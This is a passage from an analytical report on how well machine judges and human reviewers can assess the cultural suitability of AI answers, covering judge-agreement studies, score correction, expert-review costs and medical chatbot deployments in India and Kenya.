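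When human raters disagree with one another, the machine judges have no consistent scores to match. This may explain part of the weak result for the Xichangana, whose raters gave nearly every story a low score and differed on the details. It does not seem to explain the result for the AmaXhosa, whose raters agreed with one another about as well as the Luo raters did.

The focus groups' comments help to show what the judges had to detect. Some faults were glaring, such as a story for the AmaXhosa that presented *umxhentso*, a traditional dance, as a food. Others were slight, such as a patient who wore a hat in a hospital, which Xichangana participants considered disrespectful, or Portuguese that sounded Brazilian. Many stories contained nothing wrong but could have happened to anybody anywhere. A judge might perform well when the mistakes are glaring but badly when the stories are merely bland,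 though Ochieng and colleagues did not test this.

The pattern was not predictable from the names of the communities or the judges. The smallest judge, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, had the highest correlation for the AmaXhosa and the lowest for the Xichangana. A developer who tested a judge only on Luo stories would have had good reason to trust it, but would have been wrong to rely on it for AmaXhosa stories.

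### Judges that score too generously

A machine judge can rank answers roughly correctly and still give them the wrong scores. The Xichangana raters gave their stories an average of 24.5 out of 100, while the judges gave scores in the 60s. If the passing mark were 50, the judges would have passed the average story, which the raters would have failed.

Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) found the same generous grading in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, a study about the Igbo, a people of about 30 million in southern Nigeria. The researchers wrote questions about kinship, funerals, proverbs and other subjects, such as how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five pieces. A linguist and native Igbo speaker graded the models' explanations from 0 to 2 on several criteria, and Gemini 2.0 Flash graded 1,238 of those explanations.

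They measured agreement with weighted kappa, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and which penalises large differences more than small ones. Kappa was 0.83 for the quality of the language but below 0.12, close to chance, for whether the cultural content was true. The judge gave higher grades than the linguist on every criterion.

The contrast between language and culture is useful because the same judge and the same person graded the same answers. The cultural figure on its own is less reliable. The only human rater, a linguist, may have been unusually strict. Kappa also tends to be low when nearly all answers deserve the same grade, and the linguist considered only a few per cent of them correct. By 2026, the judge was an old model. When Uzor and colleagues tested it on the questions themselves, it chose the right option 97 per cent of the time but gave a fully correct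 explanation only 26 per cent of the time, so it probably had trouble grading other explanations too.

*DIWALI* (Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar, 2025) tested small models on adapting American school maths problems for Indian children. In one problem, two children compare very long fruit roll-ups. A model replaced the roll-ups with laddoos, round sweets, but kept the rest, so the Indian child unwraps something "two laddoos wide and 24 laddoos long". Five people who had each lived in a different part of India for at least 20 years rated the cultural relevance of such adaptations from 0 to 5. Their average for each model ranged from 0.75 to 2.68, while two machine judges gave averages between 2.7 and 3.6. One of these judges gave 3.2 to the model that people had rated 0.75.

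Both of those judges were small even for 2025, and the human raters' agreement was modest, so the result is weak evidence about the best judges of 2026. But newer models also score fluent text too generously, which affects any company that uses a judge to decide whether a product is good enough for a country.

However, two judges in the African study, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5, scored the Kikuyu stories 14 to 16 points lower than the community did. A developer therefore can't correct the scores by making every judge stricter.

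### Studies in which judges and people agree

Two other studies report much better results. In *CURE*, Vo and Koyejo (2026) had ten models explain whether some behaviour was acceptable in a given culture, and GPT-5 graded the explanations. Three trained annotators graded 400 of them as a check. Machine and human scores correlated at 0.72 to 0.81, and the annotators agreed with each other about as well (0.65 to 0.79 on a related measure).

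The judge and the annotators disagreed most on difficult cases. Of the 78 explanations with the largest disagreements, 38 per cent involved fine distinctions between subgroups and 32 per cent involved conflicting norms. In another 24 per cent, the judge had treated length as a sign of sound logic. Vo and Koyejo adjusted the scores for length, which raised one of the correlations from 0.75 to 0.81.

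*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) turned norms for 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, an online collection of country profiles, into 9,261 situations. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. The documented norm is that people don't open gifts straight away, so a model should advise the host to put it aside. Two machine judges labelled the models' advice as aligned, partly aligned or misaligned with the norm. They agreed with three human annotators about 86 per cent of the time, with kappas of 0.72 and 0.73. They were stricter than the annotators, unlike the machine judges in the Igbo and Indian studies.

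In the studies with high agreement, the judges did not need knowledge of the culture, because somebody had already put the relevant norm, or a description of what a symbol means, in their instructions. They only had to compare the answer with it. In *JuICE*, by contrast, a judge given a story that mentions the scent of jasmine must identify the scent as significant, recall what it means in Java, and then decide whether the story conflicts with that meaning.

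| Study | Did the judge have the norm? | Human raters | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and Koyejo | Yes | Three trained annotators | Correlation of 0.72–0.81 |
| Arif and colleagues | Yes | Three annotators, who also had the norm | Kappa of 0.72–0.73 |
| Ochieng and colleagues | No | 19 members of the communities | Correlation of 0.26–0.89 |
| *JuICE* | No | 44 native speakers | At most 48% of the errors people found |

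The human raters differed too. The questions in *CURE* come from as many as 145 countries and those in Arif and colleagues' study from 75, and three people could be insiders in only a few of those countries. A human rater with no experience of Thailand must rely on the written norm, as the machine does. High agreement then means that a person and a machine interpreted the same sentence the same way, which tests reading comprehension more than cultural knowledge.

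The stronger evidence that machine judges do well on written norms and badly on tacit ones comes from comparisons within studies. In *JuICE*, the same judges found more of the errors that anybody could look up than of those that need interpretation, and in the Igbo study the same judge was reliable on language but not on culture. Comparisons between studies can't establish this pattern, because the studies with written norms also lacked a panel of insiders for each culture, and the studies used different tasks and measures.

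But the Luo result does not fit, because the machine judges had no written norms, insiders did the scoring, and the correlations were still the highest of all. The missing facts were also not always tacit. Anyone who knows what five pieces of kola nut mean to an Igbo family can easily explain it. A better summary is that machine judges are dependable when somebody has supplied the norm, and otherwise their reliability depends on whether they have learned the norm and apply it. A direct test would have insiders and outsiders grade the same answers, and would give the machine judge the relevant norm for only half of them.

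Machine judges still have a useful role. People from the culture could write down its norms once, and a judge could check any number of answers against them. For example, an Indonesian body could supply the rule that a chatbot should ask about older relatives before it advises someone to cut off contact, and a judge could probably apply that rule reliably.

The written norm would have to be correct, however. Arif and colleagues found that 58 to 75 per cent of models' advice was fitting when they named only the country, but the share fell to between 16 and 43 per cent when they also stated the opposite of the country's documented norm. The models often followed the false statement despite having the right information. That experiment tested models that give advice, but a judge given an outdated or stereotyped rule would probably apply it just as readily.

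### Which people a judge agrees with

Even a panel drawn entirely from a culture represents only some of its people. Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) show in *Jury Duty* how much the choice of raters can matter. They generated 626 images of food, clothing and buildings, half with American and half with mainland Chinese content, and paired each with a question about how good or fitting it seemed. Such judgments can vary by culture. Americans tend to associate convenience-store food with low quality, while people in China may consider it fresh and dependable. Five raters from each country, all familiar with both cultures, answered the questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

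The Americans agreed well with one another (0.86), as did the Chinese (0.74), but the correlation between the two groups' average ratings was −0.12. A judge that matched one group perfectly would therefore have been useless as a substitute for the other.

| Average distance of six judges from… | American raters | Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|
| American images | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese images | 1.83 | 0.94 |

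The judges came closer to the insiders in both cases, but their generous ratings explain this. They gave ratings of 1 or 2 only 6 to 16 per cent of the time, and both groups of people tended to rate images from their own culture more highly. A judge that rates nearly everything highly will agree with people about the images they like, whether or not it can detect why they like them. The Americans gave 213 images an average of 2 or lower, and the judges rated these images that low no more than about a quarter of the time.

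Lee and colleagues tried to correct this in two ways. Telling a judge to answer as an American moved its ratings in the right direction but not far enough. Showing it five images rated by one of the groups did not bring back the low scores. It also moved the judge's ratings of Chinese images slightly further from those of the American raters, even when Americans had rated the examples. Using a judge from a Chinese company rather than an American one made a difference of only about 0.1 points.

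They recommend that researchers report a judge's agreement with each group separately. The same advice applies to groups within a country. *JuICE* drew its native speakers mainly from universities and acknowledges that its dataset may overrepresent the errors that younger, educated people notice.

### Correcting a judge's average

A biased judge can still be useful if somebody measures its bias. The method is simple: insiders grade a small random sample of the answers that the judge has graded, and the developer adjusts the judge's overall average by the average difference between them. Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator:

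corrected average = judge's average on all answers + average of (insiders' grade − judge's grade) on the sample

In a hypothetical example, a company has 10,000 Indonesian conversations about family matters, and its machine judge accepts the advice in 80 per cent of them. Indonesian reviewers then grade a random sample of 200 conversations without knowing the judge's verdicts.

| 200 sampled conversations | Reviewers accept | Reviewers reject |
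|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 120 | 44 |
| Judge rejects | 4 | 32 |

In this sample the judge accepted 164 conversations (82 per cent) and the reviewers accepted 124 (62 per cent), so the judge's acceptance rate was 20 points too high. Subtracting 20 points from its overall rate of 80 per cent gives a corrected estimate of 60 per cent. By this estimate, the advice is unsuitable in about 40 per cent of conversations, twice the judge's figure of 20 per cent.

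The correction works for a judge of any quality, but a poor judge adds very little to the reviewers' findings. The uncertainty depends on how much the differences vary between conversations. A difference is −1 when only the judge accepts, +1 when only the reviewers accept, and 0 when they agree. Its variance is 48/200 − 0.20², or 0.20, and the 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.20/200), about 6.2 points. If the company had used only the reviewers' 62 per cent, the margin would have been 6.7 points, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts reduced it by as much as about 36 more human reviews would have.

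A better judge, one that wrongly accepted only 12 of the 200 conversations and wrongly rejected 4, would contribute more. The variance would fall to about 0.08 and the margin to 3.9 points. Reviewers working alone would have to grade about 600 conversations to match that. So the more a judge already agrees with a community's insiders, the more human work it saves.

The correction also doesn't fix individual verdicts. Of the 164 conversations that the first judge accepted, the reviewers rejected 44, or 27 per cent. Across all 10,000 conversations, that implies the judge approved unsuitable advice in more than 2,000, and the corrected average doesn't show which ones. The Indonesian friend's case could have been among them. A company can use a corrected average to decide whether a model is ready for release in Indonesia, but not whether to show him a particular answer.

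Training has the same problem because it uses scores for individual answers. If a judge gives higher scores to fluent but foreign advice, subtracting 20 points from every score leaves the order unchanged, and training will still push the model towards that advice.

Each community also needs a correction based on its own raters' scores. Suppose a developer asked only Kikuyu raters to check GPT-5.5, found its scores about 15 points too low, and added 15 points everywhere. This would raise the average score for the Xichangana from around 65 to around 80, when the community's own average was 24.5. Within Indonesia, a correction based mostly on Javanese raters could be just as wrong for the Minangkabau. The bias also depends on the judge and the set of answers, so raters would have to grade a new sample whenever the developer changed either one.

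## How much expert work oversight would take

Indonesian reviewers would need about 17 hours to grade the 200 conversations used to correct the judge's average, at five minutes per conversation. That is a small job, but the hours add up across many communities and model versions. Writing tests before release and reading answers as users receive them take very different amounts of work.

### Tests that experts write before release

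OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a large piece of design-time work. With the help of partners, OpenAI found 261 experts in India, including journalists, linguists, artists and a chess grandmaster, who wrote and reviewed 2,278 questions about Indian culture and everyday life. The questions cover ten subjects, such as food, law and religion, in 12 languages, one of which is Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The work on each question had four parts:

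1. An expert wrote a difficult question about their own region and field.
2. OpenAI put the question to its strongest models and kept it only if most of them failed to give an acceptable answer.
3. The expert wrote a rubric, which lists what a good answer should include or avoid and gives each item points according to its importance.
4. The expert added an ideal answer and an English translation, and other experts reviewed the material until they approved it.

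A machine judge then checks an answer against the rubric and scores it by the share of possible points it earns. Adda247, an Indian exam-preparation site, reports the scores from the November 2025 launch.

| Model | IndQA score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.7% |
| Grok 4 | 28.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o | 20.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.1% |

The scores are low partly because OpenAI removed the questions that most of its models could answer. A score of 35 per cent therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5 fails two-thirds of ordinary questions about India. OpenAI also warns that the selection may put its own models at a disadvantage, so GPT-5's tiny lead over Gemini is weak evidence of which is better. GPT-5 scores 91 in Artificial Analysis' *Hindi Language*, which ranks models by how well they reason in Hindi. A model can evidently reason well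 in an Indian language and still leave out much of what these experts wanted in an answer, though the selection of hard questions must account for some of the difference.

It is harder to tell whether IndQA has led to better answers for Indian users. OpenAI does not appear to have published IndQA scores for its later models. In August 2026 an OpenAI executive told Mint (*OpenAI doubles down on India*) that performance in Indian languages was now one of the company's top research priorities in the country, but he credited feedback from startup founders. Indian developers use other tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that none had become a common standard and that developers mostly reported their own results. If each company commissions its own questions, experts may do much the same work several times.

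OpenAI does not say how long the work took. If each question needed four hours of writing, translation and review, the whole set would have taken about 9,100 hours, or a little over four person-years. The set averages 19 questions for each combination of language and subject. At four hours each, 190 questions for each of 1,000 communities would take about 365 person-years. A large company could afford that, and could use the questions to test any number of models until the customs change.

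### What a rubric can carry over

The rubric records part of an expert's judgement, so the expert does not have to read every new model's answer to the same question, though each new question needs its own rubric. The rubric also gives the machine judge the relevant norm, and machine judges have been most reliable when they have it.

A rubric for the Indonesian friend's question might give five points for asking who else is involved and three for suggesting an elder as mediator. A developer might reasonably reuse it for another quarrel between relatives, but if an uncle had been taking the user's money with the elders' approval, it would reward advice to go back to those elders. Somebody has to recognise that the new case is different, and the rubric's points don't help them do so.

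A more general rubric can be reused, but it requires more knowledge from the judge. *SIM-UT* (2026), a framework for testing medical chatbots with simulated users, has a rubric for relevance in Kenya. The rubric requires an answer to fit the user's medical condition, location, practical circumstances and stage of life. A judge can apply it to any conversation, but must already know, for example, which foods a particular woman in Kenya could buy.

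Grading against a written answer can also penalise knowledge that the expert did not think to include. *Common to Whom?* (2026), a test with 515 questions about regional customs in India, tells its machine judge that a correct answer should contain no significant facts beyond those in the expert's answer. A model that correctly described a second local custom could therefore lose the mark. IndQA's points system is less strict, but a good suggestion that nobody foresaw would still earn no points.

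### Checking answers as users receive them

The best-documented services in which experts check an AI's answers are medical. CataractBot answers questions on WhatsApp from cataract patients and the people accompanying them at an eye hospital in Bangalore. It uses GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to write answers based on documents that hospital staff selected. The user receives an answer within seconds, marked with a question mark. A doctor or, for practical matters such as appointments, a patient coordinator then approves it or types a correction. If nobody responds within three hours, the question also goes to a second expert (Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues, *CataractBot*, 2024).

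After a pilot with 49 users, the hospital ran the service for 24 weeks with 318 users, five doctors and two coordinators. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) reports that the experts received 1,797 answers to check. They approved 1,347, marked 319 (18 per cent) as inaccurate or incomplete, and left 131 without a verdict. Nearly half of the 319 were "I don't know" replies from the bot.

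Checking answers took little time. One doctor in the pilot estimated 15 to 20 seconds per question, and in the longer study experts sent their corrections an average of 1.6 minutes after rejecting an answer. At 20 seconds for each of the 1,797 answers and 1.6 minutes for each of about 300 corrections, the work comes to about 18 hours over 24 weeks, or three and a half minutes per user. But users waited an average of 160 minutes for a verdict, because surgeons mostly looked at their phones during breaks and after work. One user, who had asked about eye drops due every two hours, pointed out that a later reply was useless. Users could read the unverified answers while they waited, so they might have followed wrong advice before an expert corrected it.

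ASHABot serves community health workers in Rajasthan who visit families, mainly about pregnancy and children. Ramjee, Meena and colleagues (*ASHABot*, 2024) tried to save expert time by sending the workers' supervisors only the questions that the bot could not answer from its documents. The supervisors were nurse-midwives with 18 months of training, and at least three had to agree before the bot sent a reply.

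In 107 days the bot forwarded 264 questions and sent the supervisors 6,915 prompts, of which they accepted 1,491. Only 19 questions received an agreed answer, after an average of 59 hours, and by then the health workers had usually found the answer elsewhere. The supervisors were unpaid. Some thought the questions too basic, and some feared that colleagues would judge them for answering wrongly or admitting they did not know.

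Jacaranda Health runs PROMPTS, a text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya. According to *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, software sorts incoming messages by subject and urgency and answers about 86 per cent of them automatically. A dedicated staff of trained clinical agents handles the rest day and night. Jacaranda Health said in *Jacaranda launches open source LLM in five African languages* that people would continue to review and edit replies drafted by its own language model before mothers received them.

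| | CataractBot | ASHABot | PROMPTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 318 patients and companions | 20 community health workers | Women across Kenya's public health system |
| Cases sent to a person | All medical and practical answers | 16% of clinical questions | About 14% of messages |
| People who check or reply | 5 doctors, 2 coordinators | 15 nurse-midwives | Clinical agents on shifts |
| Wait | 160 minutes on average | 59 hours on average | Under a minute for urgent messages |

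PROMPTS has also reached far more people than ASHABot. Million Lives Club's *PROMPTS* reports 2.2 million "lives impacted", a looser count than users. The contrast suggests that paying people to be available matters more to users than reducing the number of questions each expert receives.

### Whether the corrections were cultural

Most of the corrections in the Indian services were medical or practical. In CataractBot, two-thirds of the corrections to medical answers added information that the bot lacked. Some questions involved local habits, such as when patients could resume *anulom vilom*, a yogic breathing exercise, and a doctor recalled questions about ayurvedic nasal therapy. Sachdeva and colleagues don't describe a separate category of cultural corrections, so the 18 per cent figure does not indicate how often people would correct family advice.

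Health workers also asked ASHABot social questions. One asked whether child marriage should take place, and another asked what a woman named Priyanka should do after a fight with her husband. The developer of a medical chatbot may therefore need reviewers who can assess answers about marriage as well as vaccines.

The doctors sometimes disagreed even on medical advice. One approved an answer that patients could wash their hair ten days after surgery, and another changed it to two weeks. Both versions were added to the hospital's collection of answers. The bot then replied sometimes with "10 days", sometimes with "2 weeks" and sometimes with a range, and individual doctors kept correcting it. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest storing each doctor's preferences separately. Cultural reviewers would probably disagree more often. A developer could also store Minangkabau and Javanese answers separately,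 but the chatbot would need to know which to use.

People can also overrule a correct answer. One health worker believed that iron tablets should be taken after the evening meal, but ASHABot recommended taking them in the morning on an empty stomach. Her supervisor agreed with her, although Ramjee and colleagues describe the bot's advice as correct. An insider who checks family advice might similarly replace a sensible but unfamiliar suggestion with the customary one.

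### Reading everything or reading a sample

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users. If someone who knew the user's culture spent five minutes reviewing one conversation per user each week, the work would take 100 million hours a week, or 2.5 million people working 40 hours each. At an assumed wage of US$25 an hour, it would cost US$2.5 billion a week. If reviewers were as quick as the cataract doctor, at 20 seconds per conversation, a company would still need about 167,000 of them. Reviewing every conversation would take more people, because many users have more than one a week.

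An audit needs much less work because the size of the sample hardly depends on the number of users. To estimate the share of unsuitable answers in one community to within 3 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, reviewers need

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.03² ≈ 1,067 conversations

Here 1.96 corresponds to 95 per cent confidence, 0.03 is the margin of error, and 0.5 is the error rate that requires the largest sample. One person spending five minutes on each of these conversations could read them all in 89 hours, a little over two working weeks.

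| What people read | Conversations | Hours | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation per user, every week | 1.2 billion | 100 million a week | 2.5 million reviewers |
| One conversation in 1,000, every week | 1.2 million | 100,000 a week | 2,500 reviewers |
| A sample from each of 1,000 communities, once | 1.07 million | 89,000 | 43 person-years |
| The same sample, with two readers | 1.07 million | 178,000 | 85 person-years |
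| A sample from each of 7,000 communities, once | 7.5 million | 622,000 | 299 person-years |

At the same wage, the audit of 1,000 communities would cost about US$2.2 million with one reader, which a large AI company could easily afford. Later users could also benefit from the reviewers' findings.

CataractBot offers some evidence for this benefit. A senior surgeon regularly reviewed the corrected answers and approved 205 of 290 for addition to the bot's documents. The share of answers that the experts accepted rose from 66 per cent in the first four weeks to 85 per cent in the last four. There was no comparison group, and the experts may have become less strict, but the rise is consistent with each correction helping later patients.

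Some corrections could help only one patient, such as those about a particular lens or appointment. The experts often ignored practical questions of this kind. Family advice would produce some corrections worth teaching a model, such as the importance of seniority, and others useful to only one person, such as a reviewer's opinion of a particular uncle.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The calculation treats every reviewer's hour as equally valuable. A hospital can recognise an expert in cataract surgery by training and qualifications, but the expert on a quarrel between brothers might be a counsellor, an elder or someone who went through a similar dispute, and these people might disagree. A second reviewer adds little if both are young graduates from Jakarta. Communities may want to choose the reviewers themselves, which would also take time.

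The number of communities is a guess too. Using the world's 7,000 or so languages instead of 1,000 communities would multiply the work by seven, but languages are a poor guide. The questions in *Common to Whom?* concern differences within one country. Dividing India into five regions would take almost five times the work of one national audit, because each additional group needs nearly a full sample. A small community might not have 1,067 conversations to sample. If its members had only 2,000 in the period under review, the same precision would require sampling about 700 of those conversations, more than a third.

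The audit would also need repeating for each new version of the model, so four versions a year would raise the work from 43 person-years to 172. Reviewers could save time by reusing the same questions, but they would then miss changes in what users ask and in what the community considers appropriate.

Privacy is a more serious difficulty, particularly when the reviewer comes from the user's own community. In a small community, a reviewer might recognise a family from a conversation that contains no names. Some health workers avoided sensitive questions because they suspected that somebody was monitoring ASHABot. One typed a question about menstruation and deleted it, thinking that the male field worker who had introduced her to the bot was writing the replies. Another was afraid to ask about domestic violence in case the question could be traced to her. The newly married woman in the earlier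 example might turn to a chatbot because no one from her community will read what she writes. A company could ask users for permission to review their conversations, but those who refused might be the ones whom bad advice would harm most.

Finally, a sample can measure common faults and still miss rare ones that do great harm. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contained advice that put a user in danger from a relative. A sample of 1,067 would have about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one such conversation. If users were spread evenly over 1,000 communities, each community would have about 120 of these conversations a week. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding one, reviewers in each community would have to read about 30,000 conversations, which would raise the total from 43 person-years to about 1,200.

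### Sending selected cases to people

Developers could look for serious faults more efficiently by sending reviewers only high-stakes or uncertain conversations. Referring one conversation in 1,000 would require 2,500 full-time reviewers, a large but manageable number. But if they were divided among 1,000 communities, each would have an average of only 2.5 reviewers. That is enough to cover 100 of the 168 hours in a week, so some users would have to wait overnight for a review.

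In medicine, people can specify many high-stakes cases in advance. *MATRI* (2026) describes an assistant for pregnant women in India that refers users to medical care when they report dangerous symptoms, and leaves diagnosis and prescriptions to human practitioners. *MAM-AI* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a similar assistant in Zanzibar, which list fever, a rapid pulse and confusion in the mother as signs of serious infection.

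Cultural danger is harder to recognise from the question. A request for gift ideas may lead to a gift whose name sounds like a word for a funeral, and "my brother and I have argued" could lead to a reconciliation or a lasting break. A developer might do better to check the answer as well, and send an expert any that recommends cutting off a relative, leaving a marriage or defying a parent. This rule would have caught the Indonesian friend's answer, but would have missed advice that sent him back to relatives who were wronging him.

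The instructions also affect how often a system turns questions away, and this effect was among the main results of *MAM-AI*. The final instructions include a rule that naming a country or place never puts a medical question outside the assistant's scope, presumably because a place name could otherwise lead it to turn down a question it should answer. Similarly, a chatbot that referred every question mentioning a minority could leave members of that minority waiting for ordinary advice.

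Referral by uncertainty works only if a system is unsure when it is likely to be wrong. CataractBot's records allow an estimate of what such a rule would miss. In about 240 replies, the bot said it did not know. If it had sent only those to experts, as ASHABot did, the experts would have had 87 per cent fewer replies to read. But they would not have seen about 174 of the 319 replies they rejected, because in those cases the bot had given an answer.

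General models also tend to answer when they should decline. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports a test in which Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54 per cent accuracy and an 88 per cent hallucination rate, while Claude Opus 4.5 had 43 and 58 per cent. The article defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all answers, which cannot be right, since Gemini's two figures add up to more than 100 per cent. The figures make sense if the rate covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer to them instead of declining. On that reading, Gemini declined about 12 per cent of those questions and Claude 42 per cent, so a reviewer who saw only the declined questions would miss most of both models' failures.

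These models are older and the test does not concern culture, where a model's doubt may be even less useful as a warning. In the experiments on custom and personal preference, how much a model's answers varied was at most weakly related to how much people disagreed. The friend's chatbot may have been confident because its advice would have been ordinary in much of the English text it learned from.

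The questions a system refers to experts may be difficult for reasons unrelated to culture. Audio messages made up 27 per cent of the health workers' questions but 38 per cent of those that ASHABot forwarded. The bot once transcribed a question about a baby's slow breathing as one about a "slow mother-in-law", though it detected the mistake. Agency Fund's *Jacaranda Health* reports that dialects and mixed-language questions also caused problems in early tests of a Swahili voice system. Reviewers could spend much of their time on questions that the software had transcribed wrongly, while fluent but unsuitable advice reached users without review.

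A developer can measure this weakness by having reviewers also read a random sample of the conversations the system did not refer. Suppose a community has 1.2 million conversations a week, the system refers 1,200 of them, and reviewers find faults in 3 per cent of a sample of the rest. The referral rule would then be missing about 36,000 faulty conversations a week, and the developer would need to improve it before hiring more people to read the conversations it selects.
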